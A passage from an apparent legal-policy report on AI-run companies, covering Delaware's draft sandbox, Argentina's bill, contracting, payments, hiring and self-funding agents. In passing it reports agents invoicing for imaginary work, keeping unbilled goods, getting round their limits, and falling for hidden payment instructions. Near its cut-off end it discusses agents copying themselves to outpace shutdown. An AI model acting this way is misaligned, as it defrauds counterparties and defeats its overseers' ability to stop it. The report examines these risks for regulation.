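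Companies may test their innovations only with counterparties, and a counterparty must be an "entity", a term that excludes individuals. Read literally, this rule would let Wren sell to a hospital but not to a person who wanted a birth certificate translated, and it could prevent Wren from hiring a freelance medical translator unless she had her own company. It would also exclude any shop that sells to the public. This may be a drafting mistake, because the required warning tells counterparties where to take consumer complaints. If it is deliberate, the sandbox is much narrower than its supporters suggest.

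### Who can close the company?

Wren dissolves if Holdings decides to close it, if an event named in its operating agreement occurs, or if it loses its owner. An owner that goes bankrupt automatically stops being the owner, so if Holdings went bankrupt because of another investment, Wren would have to close even if it was profitable.

A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General can also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC. The grounds include having no AI agent for 30 days, having too little capital, acting outside the stated purpose and breaking the law. The court can choose a milder remedy, such as giving Wren a month to raise more cash. An injured patient can apply only if the court treats her as a creditor.

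The state can also act faster, without a judge. The Sandbox Administrator (the Secretary of State or someone she appoints) can suspend a company's owner from the sandbox and order the company dissolved. The Administrator needs only "reasonable grounds to believe" that the owner has broken the rules or is about to, or that its conduct is harmful to Delaware or its residents.

Holdings could appeal to the committee, which the Secretary of State chairs. It could not appeal the committee's decision to a court, because the draft excludes the committee's decisions from judicial review under Delaware's administrative law and adds that they are not "otherwise appealable". The same applies to a refused application. Holdings might still try a claim under the US Constitution, which a state statute cannot rule out.

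Officials have good reason to act quickly if an agent starts invoicing strangers for imaginary work, as Qwen did, because a court hearing three weeks later would not stop the next batch of invoices. A quick suspension would stop them as well as dissolution would. Dissolution is hard to reverse, and a company closed by mistake should be able to explain itself to someone other than the officials who closed it. A court could review the dissolution afterwards without delaying the suspension.

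### Paying claims after the company closes

Holdings would have to wind Wren up. If Wren had no owner, the last owner's legal representative could do it, but no one would have to. The Court of Chancery can appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes over the company's affairs, for good cause.

Claims have three main deadlines. Wren can write to known claimants and give them at least 120 days to respond. If it rejects a claim, the claimant has 90 days to sue. For everyone else, including people hurt after the company has closed, Wren can publish one notice in a Delaware newspaper, after which they have three years to sue.

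Some of these periods do not fit together. Suppose the law passes on July 1, 2027 and takes effect six months later. Wren registers on March 1, 2028 and uses its full two years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2030 | Wren's test ends |
| April 1, 2030 | Wren publishes its notice in a newspaper |
| July 1, 2030 | The act expires, unless the legislature extends it |
| March 1, 2032 | Holdings no longer has to keep Wren's records |
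| April 1, 2033 | Last day to sue under the newspaper notice |

If a pump with a badly translated manual injures a patient in the summer of 2032, she still has months to sue. But the signed log showing who skipped the medical check may already be gone, because owners must keep records for only two years after the test. The law that set her three-year deadline will also have expired. Delaware's general rules on expired statutes might preserve her claim, but the draft has no transitional rule of its own. Extending the record-keeping period to match the last deadline for suing would be an easy improvement.

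A patient in Ohio is also unlikely to read a notice in a Delaware newspaper. By the time she sues, Wren may have handed its remaining money to Holdings. She could recover from Holdings, but only up to what Holdings received after the dissolution. If Holdings received $80,000, all late claimants together could recover at most $80,000.

The draft includes a better procedure for claims like hers. Wren can ask the Court of Chancery to decide how much money to set aside for future claims, and the court can appoint a guardian to argue for people nobody has identified yet. Future victims would then have a fund, though they could claim only from that fund. The procedure is optional, and an owner who wants to withdraw the remaining money would have little reason to use it.

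### What happens to the software?

Dissolving Wren would not shut down the AI agent that manages it. The steps for winding up cover money, contracts and disputes, but not deleting the software. The applicant swears only that it has the "technical and operational ability" to terminate the agent at the end of the test or after a suspension.

"Terminate" could also mean several things. Ines could stop the program while keeping a copy, or delete the instructions and memory that made it Wren's manager. If the agent runs on a commercial language model, she can close her account but cannot delete the model, which its developer will keep renting to others. It may matter more to customers that she cancels the agent's passwords, bank access and email accounts, because the program can do little in Wren's name without them.

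The manager might even survive through the normal process. If Wren owns the software, it is an asset, and any assets left after the debts are paid go to the owner. Holdings could put the same manager in charge of an ordinary LLC the next day. The new company would have Wren's skills and perhaps its customer list, but no rule in the draft would make it responsible for Wren's debts. A buyer takes on Holdings' obligations by buying its ownership stake in Wren, but not by buying only the software.

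A copy that the owner does not control is a harder problem. The sworn statement covers only what Holdings can do when it applies, and an agent may later find ways round its limits, as the agents in OpenAI's internal tests did. An owner who honestly swore that she could switch off her agent might not be able to find every copy of it two years later.

The committee could reduce the risk by requiring the agent to run only on approved servers, the owner to demonstrate a shutdown before trading starts, and the hosting company to confirm at the end that it has deleted the agent's files. The draft permits conditions like these but requires none of them. Without them, closing an AIC protects its creditors reasonably well but does much less to stop the conduct that caused the trouble.

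### What the public would learn

Most records that companies submit to the sandbox would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, and Quinn treats this exemption as the big transparency question about the proposal. It would cover applications, incident reports and anything else officials obtain while running the programme. Officials could share records with other regulators, including foreign ones, but sharing a complaint or the result of an investigation with another agency would not make it public.

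Some secrecy is reasonable. Owners may report an agent's mistakes more honestly if competitors cannot read the reports, and an application could contain trade secrets or security details. But the sandbox is meant to show how AI-run companies behave, and if the reports and applications are secret, outsiders could not check the state's conclusions, and a future customer could not find out whether an agent had invented price histories in its last ten negotiations.

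The committee must publish a final report within six months of the end of the last test, but interim reports are optional. If the law took effect six months after it passed, the sandbox would close on the day the act expired, and the final report could be due after that. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez expect the programme to leave the legislature "a full record", but legislators might have to decide whether to renew the law before they saw the report. Requiring an interim report a year before the act expires, with company names removed if necessary, would help.

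### A company owned by a company

Since the applicant must be an organisation, every AIC would sit beneath an ordinary company in a two-tier structure. The same idea appears in Armour and Eidenmueller's "self-driving subsidiaries" and in the European "proxy agency" proposal.

The design lets people in the upper company replace a failed manager, answer officials' questions and wind up the business when its manager is the problem. The draft requires the applicant to name an individual as its point of contact. If the owner is an established firm, it also has its own assets and reputation to lose when its subsidiary misbehaves.

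A newly formed owner like Holdings offers much less. If Wren used fraud or ran out of capital, the exceptions to limited liability would apply to its member, Holdings. Ines owns Holdings, and a second layer of limited liability protects her. She would have been more exposed if the sandbox had let her own Wren directly, as the company-law half of the draft allows. Requiring the owner to be an organisation may therefore weaken the exceptions that Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez present as safeguards.

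The two tiers protect outsiders only if the upper tier has money and people in it, and the draft doesn't guarantee either for the length of the test. The draft could require the owner to name the individuals who control it and to keep its own reserve until the last claims expire. An established company could easily meet both conditions.

### Argentina's permanent version

On May 29, 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill that would permanently change the country's company law, with no trial period first. The bill treats automation mainly as something an ordinary company may do. According to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval, a company that operates through AI agents or other autonomous software would not need employees, but it would have to put "Automated" in its name. The bill would also create a new type of company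 for DAOs.

The contrast with Delaware is sharp on almost every point of formation.

| | Delaware's draft | Argentina's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A committee approves each company | Registries may not add restrictions of their own |
| Name | Includes "AIC" | Includes "Automated" |
| Purpose | A reasonably detailed statement | Any lawful activity, if the company specifies none |
| Ownership | One owner, which cannot be another AIC | Single-member companies may own other single-member companies |

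Marval's summary mentions no special reserve for automated companies. In Argentina, Ines could probably set up a chain of them, each owning the next, without giving any of them a specific purpose. That would be cheaper and quicker than Delaware's process, but the injured patient would depend on whatever money the last company in the chain had.

President Javier Milei has described the plan in more radical terms than the bill seems to justify. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) reports that he promised a "non-human corporation" in which human shareholders would be optional. He also said that companies would have to disclose their ultimate beneficial owners, the people who profit from them in the end, but it is unclear whom a company with no human shareholders would name.

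Argentina's bill would require people even in the DAO company, the form that sounds most autonomous. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), a DAO company would need a human legal representative to sign for it and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. It would also need a human compliance officer where money-laundering rules apply. The promoter's liability is a limited safeguard because it ends once the company is registered. The representative is more useful to a creditor, who would have at least one identifiable person to question throughout the company's life.

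Under the DAO rules, a company would also dissolve if its main program became permanently impossible to run, or if it permanently lost access to the program through no fault of its members. In Delaware, going 30 days without an agent is a ground for closure. Both texts deal with a company that has lost the use of its software, which is an easier case than software that keeps running after its company has closed.

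The bill has moved slowly. At a Senate committee hearing in June, its critics raised doubts about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The government's senators revived the committee debate on August 11 (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). By then, the automated company was one of the most disputed parts of the bill, according to *Fuerte cruce entre Patricia Bullrich y Ricardo Nissen* (Perfil, 2026). A separate bill in the lower house, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana* (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina), also covers automated companies and DAOs, but its title includes "human responsibility".

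## How would an AI organisation make contracts and hire people and services?

An AI organisation can already make binding contracts through the company it runs, because the law mostly treats software as a tool and holds the user to what the software agrees. It is harder to prove what two agents agreed, undo a mistake, or recover money from a supplier that did bad work. Hiring people brings duties that a program cannot carry out alone, and some of those duties fall on the owner personally.

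### Why a contract made by software can bind

A contract normally needs two parties who intend to make it. If Wren's manager orders proofreading overnight and another program accepts, no person has intended that particular transaction.

Software can form contracts under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every American state except New York has adopted. Gabriel (2000) lists Delaware among the early adopters. Section 14, which Massachusetts has enacted as state law (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*), lets the "electronic agents" of two parties form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person who takes a step that they are free to refuse and have reason to know will complete the deal.

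The drafters traced the missing intention to an earlier human decision. They wrote in their commentary, which the web-agent company TinyFish quotes in its newsletter, that intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". They had in mind systems that reorder stock when it falls below a set level. That reasoning is weaker for Wren, whose owner, Ines, only told the manager to run a translation business. But the drafters also foresaw software that learns, and left courts room to extend the rule to it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that today's shopping agents can probably bind their users.

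Proskauer's *Contract law in the age of agentic AI* points out that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) applies only when both sides have agreed to deal electronically, though they need not use any particular technology. Where it applies, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it, but it can still be invalid for other reasons, such as requiring something illegal.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts laws for countries to copy, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. The text, published with an explanatory guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), has a similar rule on human review and adds a rule for attributing an automated system's actions. The parties can agree on a procedure for attribution. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. The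 guide describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality".

Wren's manager may run on one company's model, through a second company's platform, on a third company's servers. Under the guide, the action would be attributed to whoever has the strongest link to it, considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Those factors point to Wren. Wren could still have a claim against a supplier whose software failed, but that claim would fall under rules outside the model law.

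The model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. The status table from UNCITRAL (2026), dated September 1, covers the commission's older model laws but not this one.

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its software is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which concerned a small claim. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but a linked page said the opposite. The airline refused a refund and argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal member interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and rejected it. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of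 C$812.02.

The ruling binds only Moffatt and Air Canada. As Business Law Today notes, it came from a tribunal rather than a court, and other judges need not follow it. Moffatt won because the airline had been careless about the accuracy of its information and he had reasonably relied on it, not because the airline had broken a contract. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy. A better-prepared company might be able to limit what it owes for its agent's statements, particularly when the customer is another business.

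### When the agent errs or exceeds its authority

Wren would probably owe the freelance translator the $4,000 its manager promised, despite Ines's limit of $1,000 a job. If a court treated the manager as a tool, Wren would be responsible for how it used that tool. If the court instead applied the rules for human employees, it would consider what authority the manager appeared to have, and Wren had put the manager in charge of hiring translators. Ines's limit was a private instruction, so it would not help Wren against a translator who never saw it.

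Wren's position would be worse still if it accepted Ines's work. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) explains that a customer can ratify an unauthorised deal, or approve it after the fact. The article adds that the company providing a shopping agent might be the customer's legal agent. That would give Ines somebody to sue for the extra $3,000, although the provider's terms of service may rule it out.

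An optional article of the model law treats mistakes differently when the other side can see them. A party cannot rely on the other's automated action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected that action and the party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Suppose an AI proofreading service that usually charges about $300 for a manual quotes $3, and Wren's manager accepts. A price that low should have alerted Wren, so it probably could not insist on the deal. The translator's $4,000 is different because a high fee for medical work is plausible.

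The meaning of "knew" is less clear when both parties are software. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case decided on appeal in 2020, a fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange let a trading program sell at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and lost the case. The judges asked what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, and found that he had not been trying to exploit a mistake. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* observes that Quoine and Air Canada both wanted software treated as more than a tool. Quoine wanted the program's knowledge to count against its user, while Air Canada wanted its chatbot held responsible instead of the airline.

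No programmer decided what Wren's manager would do with a $3 quotation, but the manager's log might show that it recognised the error and kept quiet. In the vending simulation, GPT-6 Sol kept goods that its suppliers had forgotten to charge for, so this is plausible. Courts would do better to treat such a log as evidence of what Wren knew, because otherwise a company could profit from other people's mistakes by making sure no human saw them.

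UETA also has a rule on errors. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's software can sometimes cancel if the software gave no chance to correct it. This would help a customer who accidentally ordered 100 translations from Wren, but it would not help Wren if its manager accidentally ordered 100 proofreadings, because the rule protects only individuals.

### Finding a supplier and agreeing terms

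Suppose Wren wants to buy proofreading for a 120-page manual from Finch, an invented AI service that belongs to another company.

Wren first has to find Finch. It could announce the job and invite bids, as in the contract net procedure. It could also use the "agent card" from Agent2Agent, a common standard for messages between agents. This is a file in which a supplier's agent lists its skills and how to reach it. The supplier writes its own card, so a description such as "expert medical proofreader" doesn't prove that it has the skill.

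Some sellers do not want software buying from them. In March 2026 an American federal court ordered the AI company Perplexity to keep its shopping agent out of parts of Amazon's site. According to Mondaq's *AI agents are starting to act inside the transaction*, the court found that the customer's permission did not override Amazon's ban, and that the agent may have broken federal hacking law. The order was preliminary, but it suggests that Wren's manager needs permission from both Ines and the website it visits.

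Wren then has to check who Finch is and whether its agent may make the deal. A digital signature can show that the same agent sent every message, and a company register can show that Finch's owner exists. Connecting the two is much harder. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority. (One proposed answer is the digital certificate of the A-corp, which identifies the legal entity behind an agent's acts.)

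A firm can at least write down what its agent may do. Duet's *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* describes a World Economic Forum proposal called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, a single record of what an agent may do, under what conditions, and who oversees the agent. The firm widens or narrows these permissions depending on how the agent performs. The record would be useful inside Wren, but it would protect Wren against suppliers only if they could read it, and a company might not want to reveal that its agent can spend up to $1,000.

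Besides the price, the agents next have to agree on how many errors are acceptable, what happens after a mistake, and where disputes will be resolved. If Wren were an AIC, Delaware's draft would also require it to give Finch its warnings before the deal.

Model terms are being drafted for software mistakes, the most awkward part of automated contracting. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers clauses that companies can adopt without waiting for legislation. It is a working draft from May 2026 that the European Law Institute has not approved. The clauses make each party responsible for its own system's actions and offer four ways to treat an "unexpected outcome".

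Suppose the manager orders the same proofreading five times, which counts as an unexpected outcome under the contract, and nobody at Wren notices for a month.

| Option | Rule for an unexpected outcome | Is Wren bound if it stays silent? |
|---|---|---|
| A | It never binds the user | No |
| B | The user can object promptly, and both parties review what happened | Yes |
| C | It does not bind the user, who must give prompt notice of rejecting or accepting it | Unclear, because the clause attaches no penalty to silence |
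| D | It does not bind the user, who loses this protection without prompt notice | Yes |

Option A favours careless buyers, since Finch could do all five jobs and then learn that nobody owed it anything. Option D seems fairest between two automated businesses, because it gives Wren a reason to monitor its manager and lets Finch rely on silence. But it depends heavily on how "unexpected" is defined. The draft lets the parties measure this against the contract's limits, reasonable expectations, or the user's chosen settings, which Finch may be unable to see.

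Contract terms help only if someone can later establish which ones applied. Trinsic's *AAA and industry leaders launch legal protocol for agentic commerce* describes a typical deal between two agents as lacking verifiable terms, a clear jurisdiction and a route to a remedy. The Legal Context Protocol, which the American Arbitration Association and the company Integra Ledger launched in June 2026, is meant to attach all three to a transaction. It works alongside existing payment systems, according to The Paypers' *AAA and Integra Ledger launch agentic commerce legal protocol*. However, an agent using the protocol can still attach terms it had no authority to accept.

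### Permission to spend

Card payments assume that a person at a keyboard approved the purchase. Two newer systems handle purchases by agents in very different ways.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, mostly payment and technology firms. The protocol records the buyer's permission in signed digital documents called mandates. If the buyer is present, she signs a "cart mandate" listing the exact goods and price. If she will be away, she signs an "intent mandate" beforehand, which sets limits such as the type of purchase, the maximum price and an expiry date. The agent can then buy anything within those limits. Another record shows the bank or card network that an agent was involved.

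Suppose Ines had signed an intent mandate for proofreading and translation, at no more than $1,000 a job, until the end of the month. If the freelance translator's software had checked the mandate, the translator would have known that the manager had no authority to promise $4,000. She could then have asked for a new mandate before starting. If she hadn't, Wren would have had a strong defence.

The design works best when the person giving permission is separate from the agent using it. If the agent manages the company and can bind it, the agent might also hold the key that signs the mandates. A genuine signature would then be very weak evidence of what the owner wanted. Wren could avoid this by keeping the key with Ines, but she would have to be involved more often.

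x402 was released by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase in May 2025 and is meant for small, immediate payments. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a web status code that had gone almost unused for decades. A purchase takes four steps:

1. Wren's agent asks Finch's server to proofread a page.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price and an account to pay.
3. Wren's agent signs a payment, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and repeats the request.
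4. Finch's server, or an outside service called a facilitator, verifies and settles the payment, and the server sends the page back.

Neither side needs an account with the other, and a payment can be a fraction of a cent. But the record shows only that whoever held the key to Wren's digital wallet approved this amount. Any spending limit has to be in the wallet's software, where Finch cannot see it. The payment is also final. Wren cannot ask a bank to reverse it, as a card customer can, and would have to persuade Finch to send the money back.

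AP2 records permission and x402 moves money, so the two can be combined, and Google and Coinbase built an extension that does this. Both systems have moved towards shared control in 2026, AP2 through the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, and x402 through the Linux Foundation. Coinbase reported in December 2025 that x402 had handled more than 100 million payments, but much of the growth that autumn came from people speculating in new digital tokens, so the number is a poor guide to business use. AP2 is a format for permissions and has no comparable count. The Paypers also lists the Machine Payments Protocol and the Trusted Agent Protocol among the systems that the Legal Context Protocol supports, so a company like Wren may have to support several.

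### Holding the money, checking the work and settling disputes

Wren does not want to pay before it sees the manual, and Finch does not want to work for nothing. The usual solution is escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the buyer accepts the work. A licensed escrow firm might charge more than the profit on a $300 job, but a smart contract can hold the money for much less. Under ERC-8183, a draft standard from 2026 for the Ethereum blockchain, the client locks up the payment, the provider submits the work, and an "evaluator" approves or rejects it. If nobody decides before the deadline, the client can reclaim the money.

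This moves the problem to the evaluator. If Wren is the evaluator, it can reject good work and keep a copy. If Finch chooses the evaluator, the evaluator may approve anything. An independent evaluator needs to be paid, and if it runs on the same language model as Finch, it could miss the same errors.

Wren could test the work by planting ten spelling mistakes in the manual before sending it, and releasing the payment only if Finch corrects at least nine. This test costs little to run, and software can score it. But Finch could correct all ten and still miss a wrong flow rate. A sensible contract for a medical manual would therefore keep Finch liable for errors found later, even after Wren releases the $300.

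Suppose Wren finds one and Finch refuses a refund. A lawsuit over $300 is rarely worthwhile, especially if Finch's owner is abroad. They could have agreed in advance on arbitration, a private process whose decision courts will usually enforce. The American Arbitration Association already has an AI arbitrator, but Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) reports that it handles only construction disputes with two parties and no live testimony. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) explains that giving software more of the arbitrator's job may conflict with a century-old federal arbitration law.

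The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* summarises a paper by the association's president, Bridget McCormack, and the law professor David Hoffman. They favour building this system now over waiting for courts to work out the rules, because they expect courts to apply doctrines that weren't designed for autonomous agents, with costly and inconsistent results. The association would gain business from such a system, though, and *Moffatt* shows that an old doctrine can handle a simple case quickly. Their argument is more persuasive for Wren and Finch, where the evidence is two machine logs and the amount in dispute would not cover an hour of a lawyer's time.

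### What happens when agents buy from agents

Experiments have found problems well before the dispute stage, when agents choose their suppliers. The largest early test was Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. Customers wanted restaurant meals or home repairs. Their agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages, compared offers and paid. Bansal and colleagues measured success by customer welfare:

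*welfare = what the completed purchases were worth to customers − the prices they paid*

The best models came close to the highest possible welfare when the search tool gave them the right businesses, but they did worse with a more realistic search. Longer lists of results did not help much, since most agents still contacted only a few businesses, and welfare tended to fall as the lists grew.

Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received. Answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. If real buying agents behave this way, suppliers will spend their money on answering faster. Wren could reduce the problem with ordinary software that withholds all bids from its manager until a deadline.

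The researchers then let some businesses cheat, using false credentials, false claims of popularity, scare stories about competitors, and hidden instructions telling the customer's agent to pay them. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these tricks. GPT-4o and two small open models sent all their payments to the cheating businesses when those businesses used hidden instructions. These models are now old, and newer ones may resist the same tricks. But a trick needs to work on only one popular model to be profitable, and sellers can test their messages privately as often as they like.

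Sellers can also influence agents without lying. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah and colleagues had models shop on a mock retail site and randomly varied each product's position, price, rating and labels. Position on the page affected sales a good deal, although different models preferred different positions. The models tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and favour those the site endorsed. When a seller's own AI rewrote a product description to suit the buying agents, some products gained substantial market share even though the products themselves hadn't changed.

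In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then negotiated for them with a budget of $100 each and no further approval. The agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the real goods. In parallel runs, some people were represented by a stronger model and others by a weaker one. The stronger model sold for more and bought for less, but people with the weaker model rated their deals about as fair as people with the stronger one did.

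The participants were colleagues trading things like second-hand goods, so few had a reason to cheat. The unnoticed disadvantage could matter more in business. If Finch's agent negotiates better than Wren's, Ines may see only invoices that look reasonable. She could check by occasionally asking a third supplier for a quotation, which would take little effort.

### Hiring people

A program cannot legally be an employer, because an employer has to be a legal person. If Wren's manager hires an editor, Wren employs her. If a larger company lends its staff to the business, as Andon Labs does with the shop that Luna runs, that company is the employer. Delaware's draft leaves some doubt about whether an AIC could hire anyone during its test, because the draft excludes individuals as counterparties and does not mention staff.

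Wren needs an employer number from the US tax authority, and the application must name an individual who controls the company's money. Suppose the editor earns $50,000. Wren withholds perhaps $4,000 in income tax and $3,825 for Social Security and Medicare, then adds $3,825 of its own. If the software manager spends the withheld $7,825 on computing, limited liability may not protect Ines. The government can collect that sum as a penalty from anyone who was personally responsible for paying it and wilfully failed to, and the software cannot owe the penalty in her place. Ines could argue that she did not know, but that defence would be weaker if she had ignored warnings.

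**Wages.** Federal wage law can also treat an individual as an employer if she controls things like hiring, hours and pay. Here Ines is safer if she leaves everything to the manager, because the rule applies to whoever made the decisions, and at Wren no person did. A law for AI-run companies could make the owner liable for unpaid wages whether or not she took part in those decisions.

**Safety.** American employers must keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. Software can schedule inspections but may not notice a blocked fire exit, so a business with staff on site needs a person there with the authority to stop work. Injured employees are in one respect better protected than Wren's injured patient, because nearly every state requires employers to carry insurance for injuries at work, and the insurer pays even if the company is broke.

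**Discrimination.** An employer is responsible for a biased hiring decision whether a manager or a program made it. The program's supplier may be responsible too. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California in 2024 let a plaintiff pursue a claim that a company selling AI screening tools had acted as the employers' agent. But the main federal law on race and sex discrimination applies only to employers with at least 15 employees, and Delaware's own law starts at four. These thresholds spare small businesses, but they would also exempt an AI organisation with three employees, even if it had millions of dollars in sales and rejected thousands of applicants with the same biased test. Counting applicants or revenue as well as staff would close that gap.

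The manager could avoid most of these duties by hiring independent contractors, who pay their own taxes and usually have no claim to workplace insurance. Websites such as RentAHuman, which opened in early 2026, let agents book people for physical tasks. But courts and agencies may still treat these workers as employees, whatever the contract calls them, because they look at how much control the business has over the work. An agent that sets someone's hours, messages them all day and scores every task may control them more closely than a human boss would.

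If Wren fails, its editor has a better claim than most of its other creditors. American bankruptcy law gives priority to up to $17,150 of wages an employee earned in the previous 180 days. If Wren owes her $6,000 and has $6,000 left after secured debts and bankruptcy costs, she receives all of it and the injured patient gets nothing from the company.

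## How would AI organisations get money and computing power, and what happens when they compete?

An AI organisation needs money, computing power, data and access to other companies' systems, and outsiders can cut off almost all of these. Some agents already pay for their own computing, but nobody has documented one that covers all its costs for long. When AI agents compete in simulated markets, they learn to divide the market between them, and a written ban barely changes this.

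### What an AI organisation has to obtain

For Wren Translations, the list looks like this:

| What Wren needs | Who controls it | How they can cut Wren off |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Ines, the bank and the customers | Ines stops paying in, the bank freezes the account, or customers leave |
| Computing power | The company that rents out the processors | It ends the rental and switches off the machines |
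| A language model | The model's developer or a reseller | It closes Wren's account |
| Data, such as medical glossaries | Publishers and websites | They end the licence or block the agent |
| Accounts for email, payments and marketplaces | The platforms | They suspend the account |

The company that rents out the processors could stop Wren's manager within minutes. If Ines stopped paying in, the manager would carry on until the money ran out. Closing the model account would also stop the manager quickly, unless Wren used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on another machine.

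Having money does not guarantee access. Amazon and JPMorgan block AI agents that can already pay in cryptocurrency, as Daodu reports in *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (2026).

Cryptocurrency lets an agent hold money without a bank. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that whoever has the secret key to a digital wallet controls the funds, and that nobody can disable the wallet. But most purchases through x402, the system for small automatic payments, use a digital dollar named USDC. An agent that holds USDC still depends on the company that issues it, which can freeze the coins at any address.

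### Agents that pay for their own computing

Qu and colleagues use the term "self-sovereign agent" for software that earns enough to keep itself running, without a person taking part. The financial test is whether, over a chosen period,

*expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts.*

Suppose Wren expects to earn $900 a month. It spends $500 on the model, $80 on tools, $120 on servers, $20 on fees and $100 on work it has to redo. The total is $820, so Wren passes by $80. If its failures double, its costs rise to $920, which is more than it earns. An agent can therefore do most jobs well and still lose money because of the ones it has to redo.

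AI agents can already buy computing power. Bankless describes the Automaton, a free template for an agent that monitors its own wallet, economises when the balance is low and stops when it reaches zero. It can buy servers and model use with digital dollars from a marketplace that requires no account or proof of identity. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) names another such seller, Venice.ai, which accepts cryptocurrency for the use of open-weight models. Neither example shows whether an agent can earn as much as it spends.

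*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented attempt at earning, a Japanese experiment in which six agents had fixed monthly budgets and no assigned task. Each call to the language model used some of an agent's budget, and an agent that spent it all "died". The researchers also removed default instructions that discouraged self-preservation.

Early on, one agent woke every five minutes. Each wake-up cost a few cents and dozens came overnight, so the agent spent most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval. The agents then tried to make money by posting in bulk, which drew little response, and websites blocked several of their other schemes. When the researchers mapped one agent's memories after ten weeks, one cluster was about "Monetization Dead Ends".

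The group earned its first outside income in about twelve weeks. But people had repaired the agents' failures and created their accounts, since an agent could not obtain an identity or a wallet by itself. The experiment is much clearer evidence that agents can adapt to a tight budget than that they can support themselves.

Other cases depend on speculation. In Spore.fun, an online contest between agents, each agent has a digital token that people can trade. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) reports that an agent may create two "children" when the total value of its token reaches $500,000, and that it dies if the value falls too low, leaving its remaining assets to its parent. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* reports that these agents pay for their own model use. But a token's price mostly reflects what traders hope to sell it for, so the contest rewards agents for attracting attention.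 Qu and colleagues find that most agents with their own wallets depend on a single source of income, usually joke currencies known as meme coins.

There is little evidence that AI agents earn money in ordinary ways. Qu and colleagues cite a developer who said on LinkedIn that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) examined agents that supposedly invest in cryptocurrency markets and found that the vast majority do not trade autonomously. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software that buys servers for copies of itself, but the test used replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server market, so no copy had to find a paying customer.

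### How much do agents really buy?

The x402 payment system is useful for tiny purchases, for which a card payment costs too much. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11.64 million x402 payments in 30 days on Base, a blockchain. These totalled $639,049, or about five and a half cents each, so the number of payments does not by itself show that a large economy of agents already exists. At a standard American card fee, which the paper gives as 2.9% plus 30 cents, the fee on an average payment would have been more than five times the price.

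But payments are easy to fake, because a company can pay itself repeatedly and the intermediary that processes x402 payments usually covers the network fee. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, by Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), traced 136.7 million payments on Base over 280 days. About 21% went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop, and another 64% stayed within clusters of linked wallets. Some of these clusters may belong to legitimate platforms that hold money for many agents, but their internal transfers are not evidence of outside customers.

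The total value was $44.1 million. Ling and colleagues could show that $187,861 of it reached a service they could name, and at most $20.3 million, less than half the total, could be independent trade. Most sellers have also earned very little. The main catalogue listed 25,163 services on Base, which led to 811 separate recipients, and 249 of those had ever earned $10.

In *Who's Actually Paying?* (2026), Hodge counted 198.9 million payments worth $52.7 million on three blockchains and similarly concluded that most of the volume did not come from AI agents. An AI organisation that planned to support itself by selling small services to other agents would have few real customers today.

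### Cutting off an agent that can move

A profitable agent is still easy to stop if it runs in one place. Qu and colleagues call this its choke point, since the host can switch off the machine however much money the agent has. An agent that can rent new machines and copy itself to them is harder to stop. It survives if

*rate of starting new copies > rate at which others shut copies down.*

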